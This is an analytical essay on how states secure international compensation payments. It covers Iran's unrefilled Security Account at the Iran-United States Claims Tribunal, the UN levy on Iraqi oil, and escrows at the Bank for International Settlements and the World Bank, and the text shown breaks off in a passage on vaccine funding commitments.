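The two governments had agreed to settle several cases for $131.8 million. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) shows how they divided it. The largest part, $61.8 million, settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice over an Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down on 3 July 1988. Another $55 million went to an account for Bank Markazi at the New York Fed. Iran authorized the United States to send the remaining $15 million to Amsterdam. Part of that $15 million was left over from the escrow that the Bank of England had held since January 1981 for disputed bank claims.

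The settlement shows that the United States could pay a debt to Iran into the Security Account if Iran consented. But Iran consented for only about 11 percent of the total. The deposit left the balance at $195.4 million, far below the floor. A year later the balance was $183.8 million, according to a presidential report printed by the U.S. House of Representatives. By March 2001 it had fallen to $93.2 million (Bush 2001, *A Report on the National Emergency with Respect to Iran*).

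### Iran's defense in Case A28

The United States and the New York Fed brought Case A28 against Iran and Bank Markazi in September 1993. The Tribunal heard the case in November 1999 and ruled on 19 December 2000, eight years after the breach began.

The United States argued mostly from the text. The general declaration requires new deposits "sufficient to maintain a minimum balance" of $500 million until the President's certificate, and it makes no exception for a smaller balance that is enough. The United States also argued that Iran could not go back on its earlier statements. In Case A/1, Iran had cited its promise to refill the account as a reason to keep the interest out of it.

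Iran relied on the declaration's statement that the money has the "sole purpose" of securing and paying claims against Iran. It had paid every award, and by the time of the hearing it counted only two private claims still pending, worth at most $62 million before interest. Iran also pointed out that under the declaration it would receive "any amount remaining" at the end, and took this to mean that the balance could lawfully fall below $500 million before then.

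The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found the text clear. A treaty's purpose can help explain its words but cannot override them, and the stated purpose was to guarantee payment as well as to make it. "Any amount remaining" meant whatever was left after the certificate, which could be more or less than $500 million.

The Tribunal also gave a practical reason, which Iran never really answered. Nobody could tell whether the balance was sufficient without first deciding every remaining case. The United States put the pending claims above $500 million, at least eight times Iran's figure, because it counted both the private claims and its own counterclaim against Iran in Case B1, a dispute between the two governments. Iran replied that a counterclaim was not a "claim" and could at most reduce what the United States owed. The Tribunal held that a counterclaim might still lead to an award against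 Iran, so the account had to secure it too.

Iran also said that circumstances had changed since 1981. Oil prices had fallen, and the long war with Iraq had drained its finances. It blamed the United States for part of the damage, citing American aid to Iraq, attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and trade sanctions. It asked only to perform this duty in a different way, not to be released from the Accords. The Tribunal answered that Iran could have foreseen all the changes it relied on. The war had already begun when the parties made the Accords, oil prices were known to fluctuate, and pending claims were bound to decline as the Tribunal decided them. Mosk saw no relevant evidence that anything had prevented Iran from paying.

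Iran also raised a more unusual defense, "approximate performance", the idea that a party may carry out a treaty as nearly as possible when it cannot do so literally. Iran took this from a 1956 opinion by Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice. South Africa was then refusing international supervision of South West Africa, now Namibia, and Lauterpacht argued for keeping as much of the supervision as its refusal allowed. He wanted to preserve an arrangement that another party was obstructing, whereas Iran wanted to excuse its own failure to pay. Iran had also told the Tribunal that it was ready to refill the account if necessary, so it could hardly argue that payment was impossible. The Tribunal rejected the defense without deciding whether international law recognizes such a doctrine.

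### Whether it was fair that only Iran posted security

Iran's complaint that the arrangement was one-sided deserves more weight than these other defenses. Iran said that no state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation and that the United States had posted nothing to secure awards in Iran's favor. It added that states elsewhere could reduce their security as they paid off the underlying debt. It concluded that the Tribunal should read Iran's duty to refill the account as narrowly as possible.

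The Tribunal replied that the account was one part of a larger exchange, in which the American promise to end the lawsuits and attachments was no less exceptional. Mosk added that the United States had also given up claims over the seizure of the embassy. If the governments had wanted a guarantee that shrank over time, they could have written one.

This is a good answer to Iran's legal argument. American claimants lost their attachments in 1981 and could not get them back in 1992, so Iran would have kept its benefit from the exchange while reducing what it gave in return. Mosk also noted that creditors often hold security worth more than the remaining debt, and that these claimants had spent years with too little security.

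The arrangement still favored American claimants. Iranian claimants had won 56 awards by March 1994, but they had no security account to pay them. If an American company refused to pay, the winner had to pursue it in a national court. In Case A27, Iran claimed that the United States had failed to enforce one such award, and asked the Tribunal to order the United States to pay all the outstanding awards against American nationals. This imbalance helps explain why Iran resented refilling the account after most of the American claims were gone, though it does not excuse Iran's breach.

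### A breach without an order

The Tribunal ruled that Iran had been in breach since November 1992. But it refused to order Iran to refill the account, because it "expects" both governments to comply with the Accords and could not assume that Iran would continue to disobey. It said the ruling itself gave the United States partial satisfaction.

At the hearing, Iran's agent pledged that if the balance ever proved too small to pay an award, Iran would immediately add what was needed. The Tribunal appreciated the pledge but did not accept it as a remedy for the breach. The pledge was also weaker than the obligation Iran was already breaching, because Iran would not have to add money until a claimant had won.

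In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Concurring Opinion* (2000), another American appointee, George Aldrich, explained why the Tribunal issued no order. The United States had suffered no loss that the Tribunal could measure and compensate with damages. The Tribunal also lacked a domestic court's power to enforce its remedies, so Aldrich thought that the word "order" would add no force. The Accords let a winning government seek to enforce an award in the courts of any country, but a judge would find it much harder to make Iran add money to its own account than to collect a fixed debt.

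The United States had also asked for permission to pay any award it owed Iran into the Security Account whenever the balance was below $500 million, a remedy that did not depend on Iran's cooperation. It argued that this would cost Iran nothing, because Iran owned the account. Iran objected that the Tribunal would be enforcing its own awards, which the Accords leave to national courts.

The Tribunal refused this request as well, again because it would not assume that Iran would keep disobeying. It therefore never decided whether it had the power to grant the request. Aldrich had been willing to grant it but recognized that doing so might imply a lack of confidence in Iran. Mosk would have granted it and called it the least drastic remedy available. He seems to have been right, because Iran had refused to refill the account for eight years and the Tribunal cited no sign that this was about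 to change.

Iran's side was also dissatisfied. A statement attached to the decision, apparently by the Iranian appointee Assadollah Noori, called the $500 million level "unnecessary and irrational" and praised Iran for "twenty years of promise-keeping". Two weeks after the ruling, the United States challenged Bengt Broms, one of the three arbitrators from neutral countries, and according to Bush cited his separate opinion in Case A28 as confirmation of long-standing doubts about his impartiality.

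### Case A33 and the limits of the Tribunal's power

Iran still did not refill the account. In August 2001 the United States again asked the Tribunal for an order, and the Tribunal refused within three weeks. The *Separate Opinion of Charles N. Brower*, dated 21 September 2001, explains that the United States asked again so soon because Iran might otherwise have argued that the United States had waived its right to the deposits. Brower, an American appointee who had returned to the Tribunal as a regular member after the ruling in Case A28, added that Iran's breach was now "undeniably knowing".

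The United States then brought another case, A33. It asked for an order requiring Iran to refill the account, at least $100,000 for the cost of the earlier proceedings, and a suspension of Iran's claims until Iran complied. The suspension was the most serious threat, because Iran was seeking billions of dollars from the United States.

Iran replied that the Tribunal had already refused to issue an order in Case A28, that its decisions were final, and that the United States could not bring the same claim twice. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) rejected this argument. The Tribunal had refused the earlier order only because it expected Iran to comply, and Iran had not. Iran's conduct since December 2000 also gave rise to a new claim, because a ruling on the earlier years of a continuing breach does not make the later years lawful.

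The arbitrators relied partly on a dispute between Peru and Colombia over Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian to whom Colombia had given asylum in its embassy in Lima. The International Court of Justice found in 1950 that Colombia had granted the asylum improperly. When Colombia kept sheltering him, Peru returned to the court, which ruled in 1951 that the asylum had to end.

On 9 September 2004 the Tribunal asked Iran to comply. It explained that it regularly phrased its orders to the parties as requests, so this one carried more force than the wording suggests. But it refused to suspend Iran's claims, because its job was to decide them, and it awarded no costs. It said it had "done all that it can do in this matter".

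That request came almost twelve years after the balance fell below the required minimum. By then Iran admitted that it had not followed the letter of the Accords, but maintained that it had fulfilled their purpose. It renewed its pledge to add money if needed and promised to keep that pledge in force until the Tribunal disposed of the American counterclaim in Case B1. Iran's agent also pointed out that no private American claims remained unpaid.

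The account eventually returned to its required level. It held $500,058,803.01 on 31 March 2020, according to Mnuchin, with another $131.2 million in the interest account. Mnuchin does not explain who supplied the money or when. A balance only $58,803 above the minimum suggests a deliberate top-up, but it does not show that Iran made one because of the Tribunal's request.

The refill also came too late to help many people. The totals that Bush and Mnuchin gave Congress imply that Americans received less than $5 million from the account after March 2001. The account was full when no private claims were left, but it had been half empty when Americans' claims exceeded $1.5 billion. The Settlement Bank was not at fault, since it could only give notice.

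### How the United Nations collected from Iraq

The United Nations Compensation Commission avoided this problem by paying claims from a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue. It compensated people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. By its last payment in January 2022, it had distributed about $52.4 billion, roughly 20 times what American claimants received from the Security Account.

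In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for those losses, and it later capped the levy at 30 percent of the value of Iraq's oil exports. Under the oil-for-food program, through which oil sales began in December 1996, foreign buyers paid into a UN escrow account instead of paying Iraq. The United Nations moved the Commission's share into a compensation fund and used most of the rest for food, medicine and other approved imports. The Council reduced the levy to 25 percent in 2000 and to 5 percent in 2003.

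Iraq therefore had no deposits to make or withhold. The levy came out of the proceeds of each oil sale before Iraq could use them, and each new sale brought in more money. Iran's oil deposits before October 1992 were somewhat similar, because they also turned oil revenue into compensation. But Iran had to choose to make each deposit, and it could stop while continuing to sell its oil elsewhere.

This system rested on far more coercion than the Algiers Accords did. A military coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, a UN embargo barred it from exporting oil freely, and the Security Council's resolutions were binding on other states. Iraq had no say in appointing the people who judged the claims. Panels of commissioners assessed the claims, and a Governing Council with the same 15 member states as the Security Council approved the awards. Iran, by contrast, negotiated in 1981 while it still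 held 52 Americans, and it later appointed a third of the Tribunal's members.

Despite that pressure, the levy gave the fund little to distribute until the oil-for-food program began, because Iraq rejected the UN's terms for limited oil sales in 1991. A government can keep a levy from raising money by going without the revenue, although Iraq's population suffered terribly for that choice. The income also varied with the price and volume of oil sold, and the last payment came more than 30 years after the invasion. The Security Account, by contrast, began with $1 billion before the Tribunal had decided any claims, so the first Americans to win awards did not have to wait for Iran to sell oil.

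### The claims that the account cannot pay

The Tribunal's remaining work consists mainly of Iran's claims against the United States. Their total value is not public, but a 2026 article on Mondaq says they are believed to be worth tens of billions of dollars. According to the article, the Tribunal heard the largest case in 2019 and had yet to decide it. Many of the claims concern military equipment that Iran bought before the revolution. In one group of cases, over property that the United States would not let leave the country, Iran estimated its losses at about $2.2 billion in 1999, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award, Award No. 601-A3/A8/A9/A14/B61-FT*.

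The Security Account cannot pay any award that Iran wins in these cases. The Accords reserve it for claims against Iran, and paying Iran from it would only return Iran's own money early and leave the United States' debt unpaid. Iran must rely on the United States to pay or ask a national court to enforce the award.

The United States has paid some of these debts. In 2020 the Tribunal awarded Iran $29.1 million and required the United States to return several properties, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In October 2023 Iran announced that it had received $43 million in its bank account in The Hague, according to Otagh Iran Online's *Iran receives $43 mln in damages from US government* (2023). The larger sum presumably includes interest.

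A much bigger payment followed a settlement in January 2016, in which the United States agreed to return $400 million that Iran had paid into a trust fund for military purchases, plus $1.3 billion in interest. Because Iran released American prisoners at almost the same time, critics thought the payment looked like ransom, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). If the United States had funded a security account, the Tribunal could have paid an award to Iran from it without a new political decision in Washington. Because there was no such account, the timing and form of payment depended on relations between the two governments.

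Iran's newest claim, Case A34, concerns American attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, economic sanctions and threats of force, according to Iran International's *Iran files case against US at Hague arbitration court* (2026), which cites Iran's Tasnim news agency. Iran reportedly filed it in February or March 2026 over the American military operation of June 2025. Iran wants the United States to stop interfering in its affairs and pay full compensation, according to VOI's *Iran Files Lawsuit Against the US to Arbitrate Court*.

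Iran's claim relies on the first paragraph of the general declaration, in which the United States pledged not to intervene "politically or militarily" in Iran's internal affairs. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* explains that either government may bring a dispute over the Accords for as long as the Tribunal operates, although some reports suggested that Iran had filed too late. It says the 1982 deadline applied to claims by private citizens.

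The United States will probably argue that the pledge is only a political commitment, as it did in Case A30, which Iran brought in 1996 over sanctions and alleged covert operations. It may add that strikes on nuclear sites concern international security, not Iran's internal affairs. This second argument could be harder to maintain if American officials said they wanted to change Iran's government. Case A30 is still pending after 30 years, and the Tribunal generally takes these cases in order, so Doughty Street Chambers does not expect the Tribunal to reach Case A34 soon.

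The right to bring new cases also affects Iran's deposit. Mosk observed that the Security Account in theory secures claims that the United States might still bring under the Accords. If he was right, the Tribunal's President will find it difficult to certify, while the Tribunal remains open, that Iran has satisfied every award. As of March 2020, Iran had about $631 million, including interest, held in Amsterdam pending that certificate.

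## The case for the Bank for International Settlements

The parties to the 1981 Algiers Accords had to create a custodian, but the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, already offers much of the same protection. Central banks own it, a 1930 treaty bars many governments from seizing what it holds, and one of its purposes under its statutes is to act as trustee in international settlements. Libya used it in 2003 to compensate the families of people killed in the Lockerbie bombing, and in 2022 the United States moved $3.5 billion of frozen Afghan reserves there. The BIS kept the money safe in both cases but had no say in whether anyone received it.

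### Who owns the BIS and what protects it

The BIS began as a collection office for German reparations after the First World War. Under the Young Plan, which Germany and its creditors put into a treaty at The Hague on 20 January 1930, Germany owed a fixed annual payment. The *Agreement regarding the Complete and Final Settlement of the Question of Reparations* (1930) abolished the office that had handled earlier payments and gave its remaining work to the new bank. Germany paid the BIS monthly, and the BIS divided the money among the creditor governments on an agreed schedule, for a commission of 0.1 percent.

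Germany's central bank helped found the BIS on the same terms as its creditors' central banks. The BIS's *First Annual Report* (1931) lists seven founding subscribers with 16,000 shares each: the central banks of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, a group of Japanese banks, and a group of three American commercial banks that included J. P. Morgan. The BIS was neutral in the sense that it belonged to both sides of the reparations dispute, unlike the Netherlands, which had no stake in the quarrel between Iran and the United States. No single government could control the BIS, although the creditors together easily outnumbered Germany.

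Ownership has since spread to sixty-three central banks and monetary authorities, including those of the United States, China and Germany, according to Forever Wars' *U.S. Rejected Taliban Seat on Board of Fund Controlling Afghanistan's Wealth*. Two states in a dispute are therefore quite likely to be part-owners of the same custodian.

In its first year the BIS took deposits only from central banks and the governments named in the Hague agreements. One central bank could pay another through a change in the BIS's books, without going through the market. This is useful for a security deposit because the money need not pass through a commercial bank that the other side's courts or treasury can reach.

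Article X of the 1930 agreement makes the bank, its assets and the deposits it holds for others immune from requisition, seizure, confiscation and similar measures "in time of peace or war". Because it is directed at governments, it is in one respect stronger than the Dutch notes of 1981, which did not cover a freeze by executive order.

The article binds only the governments that accepted it, however, and the United States was not among the 17 parties. It does not cover dollars that the BIS places in New York. Switzerland, as host, made a separate convention about the bank, and creditors of Argentina have since challenged the BIS's immunity in the Swiss courts.

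The third attraction is experience. The bank's statutes include the purpose "to act as trustee or agent in regard to international financial settlements" (BIS 1933, third annual report). By 1933 it was already handling payments from Germany, Hungary and Bulgaria, as well as several international loans. In the 1990s it held collateral for bonds that Brazil, Peru and Côte d'Ivoire had issued to replace bank debts they could not repay. The collateral gave bondholders something to collect if a country stopped paying again.

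### France's guarantee fund

Under the Young Plan, a creditor also made an early security deposit at the BIS. Germany had to pay one part of each annuity unconditionally but could postpone sending the rest abroad if its currency was in danger. In the year from April 1931, the unconditional part was 612 million of the 1,618.9 million reichsmarks, and France was due 500 million of that part.

A postponement would therefore have hurt the creditors very unequally. The allocations in the bank's second annual report, BIS (1932), imply that France would still have received about 60 percent of its share for the year, the British Empire about 15 percent and Belgium nothing. To even this out, France agreed to deposit up to 500 million reichsmarks in gold-backed foreign currencies. If Germany postponed, the BIS would draw on the deposit to make each creditor's receipts as close as possible to proportional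 to its share of the whole annuity. By the same figures, a full year of these draws would have cost France roughly 180 million reichsmarks. France would earn interest on the deposit and, once the postponement ended, get back whatever the BIS had drawn.

Only Germany could declare a postponement, so the use of France's money depended on that decision. After that, the BIS mostly had to calculate amounts. But the Young Plan also left the BIS to set the terms on which France would pay the money in. France had been depositing it gradually, as it sold bonds backed by its share of the annuities, and by March 1931 had paid in about 69 million Swiss francs, only about a ninth of the maximum.

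On 20 June 1931, during a banking crisis in central Europe, US President Herbert Hoover proposed suspending all debts between governments for a year. France might now have to find the other eight ninths at once. The British chancellor, Philip Snowden, told the House of Commons that Britain would make no further sacrifices unless others cooperated. The newspaper report *Moratorium Finality Nearer* took this as a reference to the French guarantee fund, which it put at 25 million pounds.

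France would give its final acceptance of Hoover's plan only if the BIS let it pay into the fund monthly and not in advance. Edge, the American ambassador in Paris, reported to Washington that the French already had informal assurance that the BIS would agree. The BIS did so on 14 July, according to The Spectator (1931).

The concession was reasonable, because the other creditors would have received the same cash each month if France kept its word. But it turned most of the deposit into a promise to pay when needed. Iran offered the Tribunal a similar promise instead of refilling the Security Account. The episode also shows the risk of giving a custodian discretion over the terms of a deposit, since the depositor will press for easier terms just when the deposit is about to be needed. France's central bank was a founding shareholder of the BIS, but so were the central banks of the countries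 that stood to lose from the concession.

The BIS seems never to have drawn on the fund. Under a protocol that governments signed in London on 11 August, Germany went on paying the unconditional part of the annuity to the BIS. The BIS used some of it to service a 1930 loan and lent the rest, about 45 million reichsmarks a month, to the German railway company. France thus lent back most of what it received and had little advantage left to share with the others. Its deposit stood at 68.6 million Swiss francs in March 1932, almost exactly the same as a year earlier.

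A conference at Lausanne in July 1932 effectively ended reparations. The deposit stayed in Basel until at least March 1933, earning France a share of the bank's profits.

American officials also considered a deposit from Germany. A telegram in U.S. State Department records from the negotiations suggested that perhaps 500 million reichsmarks at the BIS would satisfy France's demand for evidence of German good faith. This would have been closer to a forfeitable deposit than the French fund was, because the debtor itself would have had money at stake. The governments settled on the railway loan instead.

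### What the BIS did when governments disagreed

The Hague agreement limited the BIS's duties over the German payments to those of an ordinary banker carrying out a trust. Disputes about the plan went to an arbitration tribunal of five: an American chairman, two members from countries that had been neutral in the war, one German and one national of a creditor power. The BIS had to accept the tribunal's rulings in its own disputes with the governments, a point on which the Settlement Bank later got better terms.

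The bank kept to this role when Germany asked for relief in November 1931. It asked the heads of seven central banks to nominate experts, and did not itself assess whether the German currency was in danger. The experts added four more members and reported just before Christmas that Germany would be justified in postponing payments. Their recommendations could bind only governments that accepted them.

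Sometimes governments gave the BIS conflicting instructions, or only some of them agreed to a change. Yugoslavia refused to sign the London protocol, so the BIS could not lend the Yugoslav share to the German railway with the rest. It put that share, about 4 million reichsmarks, into a suspense account. Romania and Yugoslavia stayed out of a similar arrangement for Bulgaria, and the BIS held back about 1.9 million gold francs until it had protection against their possible claims.

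This suggests that when the parties to a BIS deposit disagree, the BIS by default keeps the money until there is an agreement, a ruling or an indemnity. That is prudent for the bank, but it favors whichever party gains from delay. The money was also not always in Switzerland during the wait. The Yugoslav share was held in dollars at the Reichsbank in Berlin, the central bank of the country that owed the reparations.

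The BIS also had little power over a debtor that stopped paying. It was trustee for a loan to Austria, secured on the country's customs duties and tobacco monopoly. In June 1932 Austria stopped passing those revenues to the trustee's account, and from July it sent no foreign currency for the loan. The BIS protested and on 2 August gave the facts to the press.

Austria provided the currency for the interest due in January 1933, but it had made this conditional on a protocol for a new loan to Austria coming into force. The prospect of the loan probably influenced Austria more than the BIS's protest did. Like the Settlement Bank, the BIS could complain but could not make a government pay.

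A more disturbing case followed in March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague. The BIS carried out an order from the Czechoslovak central bank to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to the Reichsbank. The order was in proper form, but the Czechoslovak officials had given it under German duress. In normal times, a custodian that follows instructions without questioning them is easy to trust, but anyone who gains control of the client can easily misuse it. The Security Account is somewhat safer because each payment should start with the Tribunal's President.

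The BIS chooses whom it serves. Its clients are usually central banks, monetary authorities and international financial institutions, according to U.S. Treasury (2022), and it suspended Russia's central bank in 2022. A group of states therefore cannot assume that the BIS will hold their money, or that each of them will remain an acceptable client for as long as the deposit lasts.

### The Lockerbie escrow

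On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 to make it hand over two suspects. When Libya did so in April 1999, the Council suspended the sanctions but did not lift them. Libya wanted them lifted permanently, and the victims' families wanted compensation.

Neither side wanted to go first, so they used an escrow, as Iran and the United States had in January 1981.

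In June 2003 the lawyers for Libya and the families gave themselves until 3 July to choose a bank. The candidates were the Bank of England and the BIS, according to OODA Loop (2003), summarizing a Reuters report. The Bank of England had held the 1981 escrow. It was a less neutral choice this time because Britain was one of the governments pressing Libya over the bombing, whereas the BIS was not the central bank of any party.

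The lawyers signed the escrow agreement in August after an 11-hour session in London. Fox News reported that the BIS had confirmed a request to manage an account "from which claimants will be compensated." Libya began the transfer on 20 August, according to Dawn's *Libya begins transferring Lockerbie compensation money*. The sum was too large to send at once, but two days later the families' lawyers told the State Department that all $2.7 billion had arrived, Zee News reported.

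That came to $10 million for each victim, but the families would receive it in three installments. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for more than 50 of the relatives, described the conditions to Fox News (2015). The totals are his figures multiplied by 270.

| Release condition | Per victim | Total | When it happened | The money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN lifts its sanctions | $4 million | $1.08 billion | 12 September 2003 | Paid to families |
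| United States lifts its sanctions | $4 million | $1.08 billion | 20 September 2004 | Paid to families |
| United States takes Libya off its terrorism list | $2 million | $540 million | June 2006, after the deadline | Apparently returned to Libya |

The lawyers had chosen conditions that anyone could check, so the BIS did not have to decide whether Libya had reformed or who had planted the bomb. The conditions were almost as easy to verify as the departure of 52 named hostages from Iran.

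The conditions were also unusual because Libya had already paid in, and the money would be released only when the UN and the United States acted. Most of the victims were American, so most of the families' compensation depended on their own government. A family waiting on both American decisions had $6 million per victim at stake. Libya had given some sympathetic people a strong financial reason to want Washington to end its sanctions.

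France delayed even the first payment by threatening to veto the UN resolution unless Libya paid more to relatives of the 170 people killed in the 1989 bombing of a French UTA airliner. Dawn reported more than three weeks of delays before those relatives announced a framework agreement with Libya. The Security Council then lifted the sanctions by 13 votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining, according to The Irish Times' *UN Security Council lifts sanctions on Libya*.

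France was not a party to the escrow and had no claim on the $2.7 billion. It had leverage only because release depended on a vote it could block. A condition that depends on a political body lets every member with a veto bargain over someone else's money. The BIS could not prevent this, so the Lockerbie families had to wait.

The escrow also had an eight-month deadline. If the United States had not acted by then, the families were to receive only $1 million more per victim, for a total of $5 million, and Libya would recover the rest. This is why Fox News gave the compensation as between $5 million and $10 million. The United States needed more than eight months, and Libya agreed to wait.

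President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining trade sanctions on 20 September 2004, a little over a year after the UN vote. The same order released about $1.3 billion in frozen assets, according to MEED's *US lifts trade sanctions*. The second installment brought the families' total to $8 million per victim, or $2.16 billion.

The last condition was the hardest to meet. *Dealing with a “Rogue State”*, a law article, notes that the United States had never rescinded a terrorism designation under its current law without a change of government in the country concerned. By the time it rescinded Libya's in 2006, the escrow had expired and the families could no longer collect from the BIS. The remaining $540 million appears to have gone back to Tripoli.

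The deadline protected Libya from having to leave its money in Basel indefinitely, a complaint Iran could make about its own money in Amsterdam. The families bore the loss, although they could not control when the State Department would act. A custodian with some discretion might have extended the deadline when the American decision was near. The BIS had no such power, and Libya would probably not have used the bank if it had.

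A new settlement in 2008 resolved the matter. By then American law allowed victims of state-sponsored terrorism to pursue a responsible country's assets in the United States, and Libya wanted to protect its assets from such claims. In August, President Bush signed the Libyan Claims Resolution Act, which let the secretary of state settle the remaining claims, according to JURIST's *US reaches settlement on Libya terror lawsuits* (2008).

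Libya then paid $1.5 billion into a fund for American victims of several attacks, including Lockerbie and the 1986 bombing of a Berlin disco, without accepting responsibility for the attacks. According to MyJoyOnline, it paid $300 million on 9 October and two installments of $600 million at the end of the month. In return, Bush restored Libya's immunity in American courts and ended the pending cases, as JURIST's *Libya makes final payment to terrorism compensation fund* (2008) reported. The settlement provided another $300 million for Libyan victims.

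In 2008 the parties did not use the BIS. Libya paid into a US government account, according to History News Network's *Libya begins payments for U.S. terror victims*. Relations had improved enough for Libya to trust the United States with the money, and Bush gave up the lawsuits only after the final deposit. Libya needed new money for these payments, which is also good evidence that none was left for the families at the BIS in Basel.

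### The Fund for the Afghan People

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, and the US Treasury froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves the same day. On 14 September 2022 the United States set aside $3.5 billion of this for a new fund, according to *The United States Establishes Fund for the Afghan People* (2023). The other half stayed in New York, where families of victims of the September 11 attacks were trying to seize it.

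The Fund for the Afghan People is a Swiss foundation in Geneva with an account at the BIS. The Treasury described the BIS as an "intermediary bank" that would take no part in governing the foundation or approving payments. The custodian thus had even less to do than in the Lockerbie case, where the escrow agreement specified which events would release the money. The Afghan money is released only when the foundation's board decides.

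The board's four trustees are a representative of the US government, a representative of the Swiss government, and two Afghan co-chairs, Anwar ul-Haq Ahady and Shah Mohammed Mehrabi. The United States refused to give the Taliban a seat, according to Forever Wars. That kept the government in Kabul away from the money, but also left the people who run the Afghan central bank without a vote on reserves that had belonged to the bank.

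The board's decisions must be unanimous. The US Institute of Peace analyzed the bylaws and found that the founding trustees, acting unanimously, had very broad powers to appoint or remove members, move the foundation elsewhere and decide how to pay out money. It also noted that they could spend the reserves as well as the interest.

The unanimity rule gives each trustee a veto, including the American one. SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, pointed out that the trustees could amend the articles that require unanimity, but only by a unanimous vote. A trustee who wants the money to stay where it is can therefore block both a payment and any attempt to remove the veto.

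The rule makes the money very hard to misuse, but it also keeps it in Basel by default, with no deadline and no outside arbitrator to break a tie. Libya's deposit would go back to Libya if nothing happened, but Afghanistan's central bank has no date on which it can expect its reserves. According to SIGAR, to recover them the bank would have to show that it was free of political interference, strengthen its controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, and accept outside monitoring. A central bank under Taliban control could hardly meet the first condition.

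The foundation's stated purpose went beyond holding the money. The Treasury said in 2022 that the board could soon authorize targeted payments to support Afghanistan's monetary and economic stability. At their first meeting that November, the trustees agreed to invest the money prudently and to "further define potential disbursements", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Readout of Fund for the Afghan People Board Meeting* (2022).

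Little or nothing seems to have reached Afghanistan since then. The assets rose from $3.5 billion to $3.94 billion at the end of 2024 and $4.11 billion a year later. The 2025 increase of about 4.3 percent roughly matches what safe dollar investments paid that year, which rules out a large payment. The trustees did not approve a disbursement policy until 16 June 2026, more than three and a half years after they first met (Afghan Fund, 2026).

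The board has also met rarely. After its ninth meeting in June 2025, it planned to meet again that fall, according to Afghan Fund (2025), but the tenth meeting took place a year later. At that meeting, the board approved a conflict-of-interest policy along with the disbursement policy, which completed the foundation's internal controls, and planned to meet again in the fall of 2026. The trustees now have a procedure for paying out the money, though any one of them can still block a payment.

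## The case for the World Bank as trustee

The World Bank routinely holds money for other organizations. A group of states could open a fund there without creating a company, as the Dutch central bank did in 1981, or a foundation, as the United States did for the Afghan reserves. The Bank would bring a standard contract, published accounts and immunities that apply in almost every country. But it wrote the contract for donors, and the version it used for Ukraine lets them take back unallocated money on three months' notice. A state about to break an agreement could use the same clause to withdraw its deposit first.

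### How the Bank holds money for others

The World Bank lends to governments and also manages trust funds, which hold donors' money for an agreed purpose. In one type, the financial intermediary fund, a separate governing body decides how to use the money. The Bank, as trustee, receives and invests the money, and transfers it as that body directs. The Bank describes itself as having "no decision-making authority" over such funds (World Bank, 2024). It was trustee to 27 of them in November 2025 (World Bank, 2025).

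The contracts that donors sign set out the detailed terms. The World Bank's *Contribution Arrangement* with the US Treasury, from December 2024, covers $20 billion for Ukraine. It gives the Bank legal title to the money and requires the Bank to keep it separate from its own funds, although the Bank may pool it with money from other trust funds. Investment income stays in the fund and is used for the same purpose as the contributions. The fund pays all of the Bank's costs under a budget that the governing body approves, whereas the Settlement Bank in Amsterdam charged a fixed monthly fee.

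The Bank has legal title, so a creditor of a contributing state would first have to persuade a court that the money still belonged to that state. Iran's creditors would have had an easier argument about the Security Account, because the Tribunal treated Iran as the owner of that money.

As trustee, the Bank performs only the functions that the contract lists, and it disclaims the other duties that general trust law might impose. An ordinary trustee might have to question an instruction that harmed the people it served, but the Bank has no such duty. For a security deposit, this limited role is probably an advantage, as it was in Amsterdam.

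The Bank's immunities come from its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement. The Bank has 189 members, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Under the Articles, governments may not seize the Bank's property, wherever it is and whoever holds it, and courts may not attach it before a final judgment against the Bank itself. On paper, this protection is broader than that in Amsterdam, which did not cover executive freezes, or in Basel, which does not bind the United States.

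The Articles also bar member states from suing the Bank. This protects the Bank from a member that has lost a deposit and wants the money back. But it also means that a member cannot go to court if the Bank pays the wrong party, whereas the four banks that signed the 1981 agreement could at least sue one another.

### Accounts and contracts that already exist

The case for the Bank is easiest to make on accounting. The Bank must keep separate ledgers for each fund and report to the governing body at least once a year. It also publishes an annual audit of its trust funds as a group, with an opinion from its outside auditors. A contributor can request a separate audit of one fund at its own expense.

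The Bank also reuses its contracts. The World Bank's *PPPR Trustee Report* (2025), on a fund for pandemic preparedness, quotes a clause on financial reports that matches the one in the Ukraine contract almost word for word. States that wanted a deposit account could therefore start from a text that many finance ministries had already signed and negotiate only the changes.

Using the World Bank as trustee saves time. In 1981 the parties needed almost seven months to set up the Security Account, while the Ukraine fund received $20 billion two months after the Bank's directors approved it. The comparison somewhat overstates the Bank's advantage, because the donors to Ukraine were allies and the negotiators of 1981 had no model to copy.

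### A commitment the Bank guaranteed

The Ukraine contract's legal wording is surprisingly weak for a document about $20 billion. It is labelled an administrative arrangement, not a treaty, and one clause changes every "obligation" in the standard terms to a "term". But the Bank has also managed money from donors who made legally binding commitments years in advance, most notably in the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines.

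Pneumococcal disease, which includes a form of pneumonia, was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Drug companies hesitated to build vaccine factories for those countries because buyers might push the price down once the factories existed. To reassure them, five governments and the Gates Foundation signed legally binding commitments worth $1.5 billion in June 2009. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the foundation $50 million each.

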